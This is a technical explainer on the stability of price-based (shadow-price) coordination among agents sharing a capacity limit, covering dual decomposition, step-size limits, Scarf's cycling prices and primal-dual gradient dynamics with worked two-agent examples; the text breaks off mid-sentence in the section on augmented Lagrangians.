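# Stability of price-based coordination when the responding agents are learners

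## Shared constraints, shadow prices and the agents that respond to them

Price-based coordination is a method for keeping many independent agents within a shared limit. A price-setter charges every agent the same amount for each unit of a scarce resource, observes total use, raises the price when the total exceeds the limit and lowers it when capacity is unused. Nobody assigns quantities, so each agent chooses how much to use. An agent can be anything that makes this choice, such as a household, a power station, a computer sending data, or a program that learned its behaviour by trial and error. The price is called a shadow price, written λ, because it comes from an optimisation problem. The name applies whether or not any money changes hands.

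Much of the theory came from work on congestion in computer networks. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed the stability of two classes of rule for adjusting transmission rates, one of which uses explicit shadow prices. Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, had each network link set a price per unit of bandwidth and each sender choose the rate that maximises its utility minus the cost of its bandwidth. Electricity markets are the other long-standing use. PJM, an American grid operator, prices energy and transmission congestion by location (*Locational Marginal Pricing*). *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (2026) explains that such a price equals the shadow price of the requirement that power balances at that point of the grid, which is the cost of serving one more unit of load there.

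Warehouses and computing budgets are newer cases. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026), a supply-chain study from Amazon, treats each product's ordering policy as an agent and charges all agents a common cost for the inbound capacity used by arriving stock. Its populations include up to 500,000 agents. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) uses one price to divide a fixed computing budget among queries to a language model.

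The classical guarantees for price-based coordination assume that every agent responds to every price with its optimal choice. Learning agents are still finding out which choices are best while the price changes, and the choices they make in the meantime affect the next price. It is not obvious how far the guarantees hold for such agents.

### One problem per agent

Suppose agent i uses xᵢ ≥ 0 units of the resource and gets utility uᵢ(xᵢ), in the same units as its payments. With capacity C, the shared problem is to

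maximise Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ C.

Only the limit ties the agents together. Solving the problem centrally, as Low and Lapsley point out, would take knowledge of every utility function and coordination among potentially all the senders. The standard way round this is to replace the hard limit with a charge on the excess. That gives the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = Σ uᵢ(xᵢ) − λ(Σ xᵢ − C) = Σ [uᵢ(xᵢ) − λxᵢ] + λC, with λ ≥ 0.

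In the right-hand form, each bracket depends on only one agent's choice, and the term λC does not depend on any choice. Once the price-setter fixes λ, the whole expression is therefore largest when each agent maximises its own utility minus its payment. That choice is the agent's best response to the price, and splitting the problem this way is called dual decomposition. The agents do not need to know anything about one another, and the price-setter does not need to know their utility functions.

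The price-setter still has to find the right λ. Let g(λ) be the largest value that L can reach at price λ. For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is at least as large as the best total utility achievable within the limit, because the term −λ(Σ xᵢ − C) is zero or positive for any allocation that respects the limit. This is weak duality, and Boyd and Vandenberghe stress in *Convex Optimization* that it holds for convex and nonconvex problems alike (they state it for minimisation, with the inequality reversed). The price-setter therefore looks for the λ that minimises the upper bound g(λ).

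The slope of g turns out to be something the price-setter can observe. It is the slack C − Σ xᵢ, the capacity left over when the agents have responded, as *Distributed Large Scale Network Utility Maximization* (2009) notes in its summary of the method. Moving downhill on g means raising the price in proportion to excess use:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(total use − C)).

Here η > 0 is the step size, and the maximum keeps the price from going negative. Low and Lapsley remark that the rule agrees with the law of supply and demand. The rule also needs little communication. Tibshirani, in *Dual Decomposition*, describes each round as broadcasting the price and then gathering the responses.

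Practical systems use different rules to set the price. In *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026), a base station shares a radio channel among agents and multiplies its price each round by exp(κ(D/B − 1)), where D is the total that the agents request, B the capacity and κ a constant. Each change is therefore proportional to the current price. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* finds its price by bisection. It tries the midpoint of an interval, computes what every query would take at that price, and discards the half of the interval that cannot contain the answer. Bisection works there because each query's optimal share falls steadily as λ rises, and because the program that sets the price also computes the responses. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a benchmark in which reinforcement learning agents take part in a power market, obtains its prices as dual variables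 of the solved dispatch problem, without trying out prices on the participants. Finding the right price is harder for a price-setter who can only charge a price and observe the resulting use, because the agents may still be adjusting to that price.

### Two agents and a capacity of 6

A small example makes the mechanism concrete. Two agents share a capacity of 6. Agent 1 has utility 6x₁ − x₁²/2 and agent 2 has utility 4x₂ − x₂²/2. A little more of the resource is worth 6 − x₁ per unit to agent 1 and 4 − x₂ per unit to agent 2, and each agent increases its use until that value has fallen to the price. The best responses are therefore

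x₁ = 6 − λ and x₂ = 4 − λ, for prices up to 4.

Total use is 10 − 2λ, which equals 6 at λ = 2. At that price agent 1 uses 4 units and agent 2 uses 2. Their utilities before payments are 24 − 8 = 16 and 8 − 2 = 6, for a total of 22. Agent 1 pays the price-setter 8 and agent 2 pays 4, but the total excludes these payments because they are transfers.

If the resource were free, the agents would take 6 and 4 units and exceed the limit by 4. An equal split of 3 units each would meet the limit, but total utility would be only 21, because extra capacity would be worth 3 per unit to agent 1 and 1 per unit to agent 2. With the price, both agents stop where extra use is worth 2 per unit, so these values become equal without anyone having to compare the two agents.

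The figure of 2 is also the rate at which extra capacity raises the system's total utility. For capacities between 2 and 10, the best total utility in the example is 1 + 5C − C²/4, and its slope at C = 6 is 2. A tenth of a unit of extra capacity would raise the total from 22 to just under 22.2. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the general result that, under strong duality and where the optimal value changes smoothly with the limit, the multiplier is the rate of that change. The rate holds only for small changes, and a whole extra unit of capacity would add 1.75 in the example. Planners can still use λ as a guide to investment, and Wang and colleagues have their planners compare it with the cost of acquiring more of the resource.

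If the price-setter starts at a price of 0 with η = 0.25, the agents use 10 units and the price rises to 1. They cut back to 8 units, the price rises to 1.5, use falls to 7, the price rises to 1.75 and use falls to 6.5. Each round halves the distance to the equilibrium price. How large η can be before this steady convergence fails depends on how strongly the agents react to the price.

### Concavity, Slater's condition and strong duality

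The agents in the example have strictly concave utilities, meaning that each further unit is worth less to an agent than the one before it. Each agent therefore has a single best response to every price, and its demand changes gradually, without sudden jumps, as the price-setter adjusts the price.

Strong duality means that some price brings the bound g(λ) down to the true optimum, which weak duality does not guarantee. In the example, g(λ) = 26 − 4λ + λ² for prices up to 4, and its minimum, at λ = 2, is 22, which equals the true optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe explain that strong duality usually holds for convex problems (here, concave utilities under a limit on total use) and that certain extra conditions guarantee it. The best known is Slater's condition, which requires that some allocation satisfy the limit with room to spare. In the example, using nothing at all does so. For a linear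 limit, such as a cap on a sum, an allocation that just meets the limit is enough. Slater's condition is therefore rarely the obstacle in resource sharing, and whether the utilities are concave is the greater concern.

Strong duality also implies complementary slackness, so the equilibrium price is positive only if the limit binds. With a capacity of 12, the two agents would use 10 units and the price would be 0.

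If the same two agents can choose only 0 or 4 units, the problem is no longer concave. Four units are worth 16 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2, so agent 1 buys at any price below 4 and agent 2 at any price below 2. The best allocation within the limit serves agent 1 alone, for a total utility of 16. The lowest value of g is 20, again at a price of 2, so the duality gap is 4. A price of 3 would produce the best allocation, but the price rule would then lower the price because two units would be unused. At a price of 2, total use jumps between 4 and 8, and no price makes the agents use exactly 6.

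### Kinds of responder

An optimal responder moves immediately to its best response to the current price. At a price of 2, agent 1 uses 4 units, whatever it used in the previous round. To respond this way, an agent must know its own utility function and be able to maximise it. This is a fair assumption when the utility function is a short formula, but a poor one for most software that learns.

A gradient responder moves a small step in whichever direction raises its utility minus its payment. If agent 1 is using 6 units when the price is 2, its marginal utility is zero but it pays 2 per unit, so with a step size of 0.1 it cuts its use to 5.8. When the price also moves in small steps, the combined process is called primal-dual dynamics. Qu and Li (2018), in *On the Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics*, list power grids, wireless communication and distributed optimisation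 among the applications of these dynamics.

No-regret learners are guaranteed an average payoff that approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight, but this guarantee does not restrict what they do in any particular round.

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, a rule from situations to actions, from the rewards it receives. Prices affect the agent through these rewards. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, trains its policy on accuracy minus priced costs for tokens, latency and the size of the graph it consults. A dual update adjusts the prices to enforce a budget for each. A problem of this type, with limits on expected cumulative cost, is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It is difficult because every price change alters the reward that the agent is learning to maximise.

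The agents so far are price-taking, so they treat λ as given. A price-anticipating agent accounts for its own effect on λ and may demand less to keep the price low. *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* studies this behavior in electricity as a bilevel problem, where load shifts between locations at the upper level and the market clears at the lower level. In *PowerMarketJax*, learning agents can discover that changing their offers moves the price, because the market clears on the offers generators submit and true generation costs are used only to calculate profit.

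### Four meanings of "stable"

Research on these systems uses the word "stable" for at least four properties, and a proof of one can leave the others open.

Even if the price λ converges to a fixed value, the agents' choices may not come to match, as Boyd warns in *Decomposition Methods*. Strict convexity of the costs (or strict concavity of the utilities, in a maximisation) guarantees that they do. The agents with lumpy choices illustrate the problem. If the price-setter shrinks its steps towards zero, but slowly enough that the price can still travel any distance, λ settles at 2, but agent 2 keeps switching between 0 and 4 units for ever.

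The agents' current behaviour may converge, which is called last-iterate convergence. In the original example, their actual use would approach 4 and 2 units. Qu and Li prove that behaviour and the price both converge. Behaviour can also converge when prices do not, the reverse of the case Boyd warns about. Low and Lapsley find that the optimal transmission rates are unique but the optimal link prices may not be, because a sender responds only to the sum of the prices along its path.

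Average behaviour may converge even while current behaviour cycles. This happens in the example with lumpy choices when η is constant at 0.25 and the price starts at 1.75. Both agents buy, total use is 8, and the price rises to 2.25. Agent 2 then drops out, total use falls to 4, and the price returns to 1.75. The cycle repeats forever, but agent 1 always uses 4 units and agent 2 averages 2, which are the equilibrium quantities in the original example. Matching the equilibrium on average is enough for a monthly computing budget, where high and low use even out, but not for a loading dock that would receive 8 units every other day.

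Finally, the agents may respect the limit throughout, with total use at or below C in every round. Convergence does not guarantee this. In the orderly run from a price of 0, both price and behaviour converge, but use of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 units exceeds the capacity every time. Such overuse before the system settles is called transient violation. Starting from a price of 4 instead gives use of 2, 4, 5 and 5.5 units, which stays within the limit but leaves some capacity unused in each of these rounds. *Safe Dual Gradient Method for Network Utility Maximization Problems* (2022) modifies the dual method so that every iteration yields an allocation within the limits. The radio base station uses a cruder method, rationing, in which it grants requests in order of their value per unit of channel for as long as they fit and rejects the rest.

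## Agents that respond optimally to each price

If every agent immediately moves to its best response, each new price depends only on the previous one. This makes convergence much easier to prove than when agents are still adjusting. The classical convergence guarantee also requires sufficiently concave utilities and small enough price steps.

### The step-size limit

The price rule is gradient descent on the dual function g. Gradient descent can overshoot when the slope changes a lot within one step, and the slope of g changes quickly when agents react sharply to the price.

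Strong concavity limits that reaction. A utility function is strongly concave with modulus μ > 0 if each extra unit lowers the marginal utility by at least μ. An agent with such a utility changes its use by at most 1/μ when the price changes by 1. It also has only one best response to each price, so g has a well-defined slope everywhere. *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* (2015) derives this last point from Danskin's theorem, a result about the slopes of functions defined as maxima.

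With several resources, a matrix A converts the agents' actions x into resource use Ax, and λ becomes a list of prices. Let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. If the prices change by Δ, the charges on the agents' actions change by at most ‖A‖ · ‖Δ‖. The actions then change by at most 1/μ times that amount, and resource use changes by at most ‖A‖ times the change in actions. The slope of g therefore changes by at most K = ‖A‖²/μ per unit of price.

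For a function with this property, each update lowers g by at least

(1/η − K/2) × (size of the price change)².

The bracket is positive when η < 2/K = 2μ/‖A‖². With any fixed step below that limit, g falls until the price stops changing, and the agents' use settles as the price does. Low and Lapsley compare the dual function to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until a system comes to rest.

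### Three step sizes in the example

In the example with two agents and a capacity of 6, μ is 1 and A is a row of two ones, so ‖A‖² is 2 and the limit on η is 1. Direct calculation gives the same limit. Total use is 10 − 2λ for prices up to 4, so the update is λ ← λ + η(4 − 2λ). Each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium price of 2 by 1 − 2η, so the distance shrinks only when η is below 1.

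The quantity 2η is the loop gain, the share of a price error that one update corrects once the agents have reacted. If the gain is below 1, the price approaches equilibrium from one side. If the gain is between 1 and 2, the price overshoots, but by less each time. If the gain is above 2, each error is larger than the last. Each run in the table starts at a price of 0.

| Step η | Loop gain | First five prices | Total use at those prices |
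|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0, 1.6, 1.92, 1.98, 2.00 | 10, 6.8, 6.16, 6.03, 6.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0, 3.6, 0.72, 3.02, 1.18 | 10, 2.8, 8.56, 3.95, 7.64 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 0, 4.4, 0, 4.4, 0 | 10, 1.6, 10, 1.6, 10 |

The run with η = 0.9 converges, but the agents exceed the capacity in every other round on the way. With η = 1.1, under the formula alone, the price swings would keep growing. They stop growing because neither prices nor quantities can be negative. At a price of 4.4, agent 2 uses nothing and agent 1 uses 1.6 units. The rule then gives a price of −0.44, so the price-setter charges 0 instead and the cycle repeats. A price that starts at 1.9, very close to equilibrium, ends up in the same cycle after about 20 rounds.

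A step of 0.5 would bring the price to 2 in a single update, because the gain would be exactly 1. Newton's method is designed to produce this gain by dividing each step by the slope of demand. Low and Lapsley reject it for their network because each link would need the second derivatives of the utility functions of senders elsewhere.

Memory in the price rule also allows larger steps. *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Networked Optimization* (2012) adds a fraction β, below 1, of the previous price change to each new one, and proves convergence for steps up to 1 + β times the ordinary limit. In the example, β = 0.5 raises the limit to 1.5. With η = 1.1, the price would then move through 0, 4.4, 1.76, 0.97, 2.84 and 1.93 and settle at 2.

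### Why more agents mean smaller steps

When n agents share one resource and each unit of action uses one unit of it, ‖A‖² equals n and the limit becomes 2μ/n. All the agents see the same price rise, and each cuts back without allowing for the others' cuts, so their combined reaction grows with n.

A smaller η does not necessarily slow convergence. Ten similar agents together react five times as strongly as two, so an η one-fifth as large gives the same loop gain and the same progress per round. A price-setter can make this adjustment automatically by responding to excess use per agent. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) does this with a price rule that divides total use by the number of agents.

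A safe step can become unsafe if more agents join without the price-setter's knowledge. A step of 0.9 is safe for the two agents in the example, but a third agent with the same curvature would raise the loop gain to 2.7, which is too high. Even a step of 0.4 fails once there are five such agents.

Curvature can also vary with the price. At price λ, an agent with utility log x uses 1/λ units, so a small price change affects its use a hundred times as much at a price of 0.1 as at a price of 1. No single μ holds at every price unless something caps the agent's use, and a high cap gives a small μ and therefore a very small step. Lu and Johansson (2015), in *Convergence Analysis of Approximate Primal Solutions in Dual First-Order Methods*, call the usual assumption of one bound for all prices "rather restrictive" and prove convergence rates for the agents' allocations under bounds that hold only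 locally.

### The network version

Low and Lapsley's step-size limit for a network with a price on every link, in the notation of *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Networked Optimization*, is

η < 2/(u · l · s),

where l is the number of links on the longest path, s is the number of senders on the most heavily shared link, and u is the largest value of 1/μ among the senders. The product l · s takes the place of ‖A‖², which it can exceed but never fall below. This makes the limit cautious, but a network operator can work it out from two counts. Path length matters because a sender on a long path can face price rises on all its links at once.

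Low and Lapsley tested the rule on two personal computers carrying three connections, which started 40 seconds apart. The software recalculated prices every half second. The measured rates stayed close to the theoretical optimum as connections came and went, and a sender whose utility was doubled received twice the bandwidth of the others. They claim this tracking only where conditions change slowly compared with how fast the algorithm converges. That condition is harder to meet with learning agents, because their response to a given price changes as they learn.

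A second theorem in the same article covers links and senders that use outdated information. It guarantees convergence if the time between updates is bounded and the step size is small enough. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, showed that the proof wrongly assumes a certain expression is never negative, giving values for which it equals −19. The theorem still holds under his corrected proof, in which the safe step size shrinks as the bound on delay grows.

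These guarantees apply to current behaviour as well as averages. For a class of separable problems with linear constraints, *On linear convergence of a distributed dual gradient algorithm* (2014) proves that current behaviour converges linearly, meaning that the bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor each round. For more general constraints the guarantee is weaker: *Iteration complexity analysis of dual first order methods for conic convex programming* (2014) obtains an error after k rounds of order 1/√k for current behaviour and 1/k for the average.

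### Linear utilities

An agent with linear utility values every unit equally, so μ is 0 and the safe step shrinks to 0. Suppose that agent 1 now values each unit at 6 and agent 2 at 4, and that neither can use more than 4 units. The best division of the capacity of 6 is again 4 units for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, and the equilibrium price is 4. At that price, however, agent 2 is indifferent between all quantities from 0 to 4, so the price alone does not lead it to choose 2. Total use is 8 units at prices just below 4 and drops to 4 units at prices just above it.

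With η = 0.3 and a starting price of 0, the price rises by 0.6 each round until it reaches 4.2, then alternates between 3.6 and 4.2 forever. A smaller η narrows this range, but agent 2 still jumps between zero and its maximum. Reinforcement learning agents can similarly jump between policies when a price crosses a threshold.

As in the earlier example with lumpy choices, averages behave much better, and the price rule itself shows why. Every update raises the price by at least η times the excess use, so the excesses add up to no more than the total price rise divided by η. Over T rounds from a price of 0,

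average excess use ≤ λ_T / (ηT),

where λ_T is the price after T updates. If the price stays bounded, the average excess must shrink towards zero. In the linear example it is 0.12 units after 100 rounds and 0.012 after 1,000, although actual use never stops swinging between 4 and 8.

Slater's condition, which requires that some allocation leave capacity to spare, bounds the equilibrium price. For any such allocation, the price cannot exceed the gap between the best total utility and that allocation's utility, divided by its spare capacity. In the example, the best total utility is 32, and using nothing gives zero utility and leaves 6 units spare, so the equilibrium price is at most 32/6, or about 5.33.

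Nedić and Ozdaglar (2007), in *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods*, turned averaging into a method with guarantees at every iteration. They keep η constant, average the agents' responses, and use Slater's condition to bound both the violation of the limit and the loss of utility. "Subgradient" refers to the slopes available at a kink, such as the one g has at a price of 4 in the linear example. A larger η reduces the average violation sooner but can leave a larger loss of utility. Setting η in proportion to 1/√T, as *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* does, balances the two and makes both errors of order 1/√T, so cutting them tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

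Much of the violation in an average can come from the early rounds. *On the Convergence Time of Dual Subgradient Methods for Strongly Convex Programs* studies sliding averages, which discard those rounds, and finds faster convergence under additional assumptions on the dual function. In the linear example, the average over rounds 51 to 100 is exactly 6 units.

In *Multiple-response agents* (2025), each agent reports several responses that are close to its best, and a coordinator mixes them to stay within the limit. At a price of 4.2, agent 2 would lose only 0.8 by using 4 units instead of none, so it could report both and the coordinator could settle on 2. In tests, the method typically found a feasible, near-optimal allocation within a few tens of iterations. Unlike coordination by price alone, it requires agents to accept a mixture that someone else has chosen.

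### Scarf's cycling prices

Prices can fail to converge for reasons other than step size and curvature. *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes an economy in which prices circle the equilibrium forever, even when they move continuously and every consumer responds optimally.

Scarf's economy has three goods and three consumers. The first consumer owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, with utility min(x₁, x₂). The second owns good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and the third owns good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. Each consumer's only income comes from the good it owns, and each price rises at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good. Equilibrium requires all three prices to be equal.

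As the prices move, the sum of their squares stays constant because consumers spend exactly what they earn. In this economy, the product p₁p₂p₃ also stays constant. If the squares sum to 3, equilibrium is at prices of (1, 1, 1), where the product is 1, and any other prices whose squares sum to 3 have a smaller product. Prices of (1.4, 1, 0.2), for example, have a product of 0.28. Since the product cannot change, prices that start there can never reach equilibrium.

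This happens because prices affect incomes. Suppose all prices start equal and good 1 becomes slightly more expensive. The third consumer buys less of it, but the first consumer, who owns it, is now richer and keeps more of it, and the two changes cancel. The first consumer also buys more of good 2, so the price of good 2 rises next, and the disturbance passes from good to good without shrinking.

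Scarf's simplest example is extreme, but he also constructed others with smooth preferences and less uneven ownership, and concluded that instability is "a relatively common phenomenon". *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) tested a laboratory market built on his example and found that average transaction prices orbited in the predicted direction, and converged in the versions where theory predicted convergence.

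Whether prices converge can depend on the adjustment rule. Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable General Equilibrium*, note that prices spiral outwards in Scarf's economy under ordinary adjustment in discrete steps. They prove that prices converge there under a method from the extragradient family, in which the price-setter tries out a price change, then uses the excess demand at the trial prices to make the actual change. Their more general result assumes that excess demand varies smoothly enough along the path of prices, which is hard to check before running the process. In their experiments, the method was slowest with linear consumers.

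The shared-capacity problem escapes Scarf's cycle because agents measure payments in the same units as utility and can always afford them. A price change does not make an agent richer or poorer in a way that alters what it wants. Let x be an agent's best response to prices p, and y its best response to prices q. Since x is at least as good as y at prices p, and y at least as good as x at prices q, adding the two inequalities gives

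(p − q) · (x − y) ≤ 0.

Each agent's demand therefore moves against the price change or stays the same, and so does total demand. As a result, prices that adjust continuously never move further from equilibrium. Total demand also gives the slope of the single function g, which has no counterpart in Scarf's economy. Prices that keep moving downhill on g cannot return to where they began.

Wanting goods in fixed proportions does not by itself cause the cycling. A sender in Low and Lapsley's network needs equal bandwidth on every link of its path, just as Scarf's consumers need equal amounts of two goods, yet the network's prices converge. Unlike Scarf's consumers, the sender does not earn its income by selling the goods being priced, so price changes do not alter its income. If a system gave agents tradable quotas and let them pay only with what their quotas earned, income effects would return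 and the argument from g would no longer apply.

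## Agents that adjust by gradient steps

An agent that cannot calculate its best response may still be able to tell whether slightly more of the resource would be worth the price. That is all a gradient responder needs. If the price-setter also moves in small steps, two equations describe the process:

xᵢ′ = k_x (mᵢ − λ) for each agent i,

λ′ = k_λ (total use − C).

The prime marks a rate of change over time, mᵢ is the agent's marginal utility at its current use, and k_x and k_λ are the speeds at which the agents and the price adjust. As before, the price cannot fall below zero. Under these primal-dual dynamics, use now depends on both the current price and how much the agents were using when the price changed, so they may still be cutting back after the price has risen far enough.

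Use and price both stop changing only at a saddle point of the Lagrangian L, where no change in use would raise L and no change in price would lower it. In the example with a capacity of 6, the agents use 4 and 2 units at the saddle point, and the price is 2.

The dynamics are older than the network research described earlier. *Asymptotic convergence of constrained primal-dual dynamics* (Cherukuri, Mallada and Cortés, 2015) traces them to a 1956 article by Kose and a 1958 book by the economists Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa. The book also contains an early convergence proof, which tracks the distance between the system and its saddle point.

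### Distance to equilibrium

The modern form of that argument builds a Lyapunov function from this distance. Let stars mark equilibrium values, and weight each squared error by the speed of the variable concerned:

V = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)² / 2k_x + (λ − λ*)² / 2k_λ.

A price that is too high pushes use down, which changes V at the rate −(λ − λ*)(total use − C). Use that is too high pushes the price up, which changes V by the same amount with the opposite sign. When the limit binds at equilibrium, the two effects cancel exactly and leave

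V′ = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ*)(mᵢ − mᵢ*).

With concave utilities, marginal utility never rises with use, so no term in this sum is positive and V cannot grow. The price floor does not change this, because it only stops the price from moving further below an equilibrium price, which is at least zero.

V might still stop falling before the system reaches equilibrium. In the example, V′ = −(x₁ − 4)² − (x₂ − 2)², which is zero whenever the agents use 4 and 2 units, even if the price is 3. But the agents would not stay there, because each values a further unit at 2 and pays 3 for it. Both start to cut back, and V starts to fall again. LaSalle's invariance principle generalises this reasoning to show that the system must approach states in which V could remain constant forever. If all utilities are strictly concave, equilibrium is the only such state.

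The price floor makes a rigorous proof harder, because the equation for λ changes abruptly when the price reaches zero. Feijer and Paganini (2010), in *Stability of primal–dual gradient dynamics and applications to network optimization*, treated the system as switching between two modes, with the price either free or held at zero. The version of LaSalle's principle they used requires neighbouring paths to switch modes at nearly the same times. Cherukuri and colleagues found a one-agent problem that violates this requirement, in which one path touches a price of zero for an instant and leaves again, while paths that start arbitrarily close to it stay at zero for some time. The paths remain close together, and Feijer and Paganini's conclusion that the system converges still holds. Cherukuri and colleagues used a version of the principle that allows abrupt changes to prove that use and price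 converge from any starting point under strict concavity and Slater's condition.

Later work requires strict concavity only near equilibrium. *Saddle-point dynamics* (2015) proves that strict concavity near the saddle points is enough for paths that start nearby to converge to them. Cherukuri, Mallada and colleagues (2016), in *The role of convexity in saddle-point dynamics*, proved convergence from every starting point when the utilities are concave everywhere and strongly concave near the saddle point. An agent's marginal utility can therefore be constant over some range, as long as that range is away from equilibrium.

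### The damping ratio

Convergence can still involve a long series of swings. To see how long, suppose that n agents share the resource and that each extra unit lowers every agent's marginal utility by 1, as in the example. Write y for total use minus capacity and p for the price minus its equilibrium value. Adding up the agents' equations gives

y′ = −k_x y − n k_x p, and p′ = k_λ y.

Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first leaves an equation in the price alone, p″ + k_x p′ + n k_x k_λ p = 0. Its solutions are built from terms e^{st}, where

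s² + k_x s + n k_x k_λ = 0.

A weight on a spring obeys the same equation. The term n k_x k_λ acts as the stiffness that pulls the price back, and k_x acts as the friction. The damping ratio compares the friction with the least amount that would prevent oscillation:

ζ = ½ √(k_x / (n k_λ)).

Differences between the agents' errors play no part in the oscillation. They shrink steadily at the rate k_x.

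With two agents and equal speeds, ζ is about 0.35, so the system oscillates. If both speeds are 1 and the agents begin at their best responses to a price of 0, they use 10 units in total. Their use first falls to the capacity of 6 at time 1.46, but by then the price has reached 3.36. The agents keep cutting until they use 4.78 units, and the falling price brings them back up to 6.37 at time 4.75. Each swing is about 30% as large as the one before it.

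A smooth return requires ζ of at least 1, so k_x must be at least 4n times k_λ, or 8 times in the example. With k_x = 8 and k_λ = 1, the price rises to 2 and total use falls to 6, both without overshooting. The agents exceed the limit throughout, so damping removes the wasteful dip in use but does not prevent the initial overuse.

The required ratio of agent speed to price speed grows with the number of agents. A hundred agents that adjust at the same speed as the price have a damping ratio of only 0.05, and they would have to move 400 times as fast as the price to avoid oscillation. If the price-setter responds to excess use per agent, k_λ becomes k_λ/n, and a ratio of 4 is enough for any number of agents. The required ratio is even more sensitive to curvature. If each extra unit lowers marginal utility by μ instead of 1, the damping ratio is μ times as large and the required ratio of speeds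 becomes 4n/μ². With μ = 0.1, two agents would have to move 800 times as fast as the price. As the ratio goes to infinity, the agents become the optimal responders of the previous section.

### Exponential convergence

The formula above covers agents with identical curvature and a price that stays positive. Qu and Li proved that more varied agents also converge exponentially when total use must equal a fixed amount, meaning that their distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as some fixed e^{−rt}. The proof assumes that each agent's marginal utility falls by between μ and ℓ per extra unit, and that no limit is a combination of the others.

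The distance V is not enough to prove this result, because it momentarily stops falling whenever the agents' use is at equilibrium but the price is wrong. Qu and Li therefore add a term proportional to the price error times the excess use. When use is at equilibrium but the price is too high, use is about to fall below the limit, so this product is falling while V is level. With suitable weights, the combined quantity shrinks at a guaranteed rate everywhere.

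With k_x set to 1, their theorem gives

r = ½ min( k_λ κ₁ / 4ℓ, κ₁ μ / 4κ₂ ),

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of AAᵀ, with A the resource-use matrix from the previous section. In the example, κ₁ and κ₂ are both 2 and equal speeds give r = 1/8. The true rate is 1/2, so the guarantee is safe but pessimistic.

Only the first expression in the minimum contains k_λ, so a faster price eventually stops improving the guarantee. Similarly, in Qu and Li's simulations with five variables and two constraints, speeding up the price beyond a certain point did not speed up convergence. They wrote that this "may be worth further studying". The equation for s suggests an explanation. Once the damping ratio is below 1, both solutions have a real part of −k_x/2, whatever the value of k_λ. A faster price then produces faster oscillations, but they take just as long to die away.

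Exponential convergence also holds when the process moves in rounds, as long as the steps are small enough. In the example, when the agents and the price-setter both calculate their moves from the values at the start of the round, the process converges only if the price step η is below 1/n, or 0.5. A price step of 0.9, which converged with optimal responders, now makes the system spiral away from equilibrium. The order of moves is partly responsible. If the price-setter waits to see the agents' new use before each update, as it did in the previous section, a price step of 0.9 converges with an agent step of 0.1.

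Not every agent needs a curved utility for the process to converge. Chen and Li (2019), in *Exponential Stability of Primal-Dual Gradient Dynamics with Non-Strong Convexity*, divided the agents into a group with strongly concave utilities and a group whose utilities are merely concave. They proved exponential convergence when the second group's utilities are linear or quadratic, or meet a further condition, provided that the first group's use alone can move total use of each resource independently. Suppose that agent 2 values every unit at exactly 2. The equilibrium is unchanged, and agent 1's curvature alone damps the movements of both agents. At equal speeds, the oscillations then die away at a rate of 0.22 instead of 0.5. If several agents had this same linear utility, their combined use would settle, but the division among them would depend on where they started.

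### Circling when utilities are linear

If nobody's marginal utility changes with use, the friction disappears. In the linear example from the previous section, where each unit is worth 6 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2, agent 1 stays at its maximum of 4 units for as long as the price is below 6. The rest of the system is

x₂′ = k_x (4 − λ), and λ′ = k_λ (x₂ − 2).

V′ is now zero everywhere, so V never changes. If agent 2's use and the price adjust at equal speeds, they trace a circle around the equilibrium of 2 units and a price of 4. If agent 2 starts with 3 units at that price, its use swings between 1 and 3 units and the price between 3 and 5, without ever settling. Their averages over a full circle equal the equilibrium values.

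Discrete steps move the path away from equilibrium, because each step follows a straight line that leaves the circle. If the price-setter and agent 2 move simultaneously with step size h, each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h². At h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in about 139 rounds. By then agent 2 is reaching its limits of 0 and 4 units, which prevent further growth. If the price-setter waits for agent 2's new use before changing the price, the path neither grows nor shrinks in the long run.

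In smooth concave problems without floors or caps, circling of this kind is the only way the dynamics can fail to converge to equilibrium. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, proved that every path approaches a motion that stays at a constant distance from each saddle point, and that this motion obeys linear equations even when the original dynamics are nonlinear. Ruling out such circling is therefore enough to prove convergence.

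They also showed that when such oscillations exist, arbitrarily small random disturbances can produce unbounded variance. Nothing damps the oscillations, so the effects of disturbances accumulate. Learning agents are prone to this problem because they usually estimate marginal utility from noisy experience. Strong concavity gives some protection. Cherukuri and colleagues proved that bounded disturbances cause only a bounded error in problems with equality constraints and strong concavity everywhere.

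### Adding the missing damping

An augmented Lagrangian creates friction by charging agents for current excess use as well as for the price that has built up. Each agent pays

λ + ρ(total use − C)

per unit, or nothing if this is negative, where ρ > 0 sets the size of the surcharge. At equilibrium with a binding limit, the excess is zero and so is the surcharge, which leaves the equilibrium where it was. Away from equilibrium, agents start cutting back as soon as use exceeds the limit, before the price has had time to rise. They also stop cutting sooner, because the surcharge becomes a discount once use falls below the limit.

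With n agents of curvature μ, the damping ratio becomes

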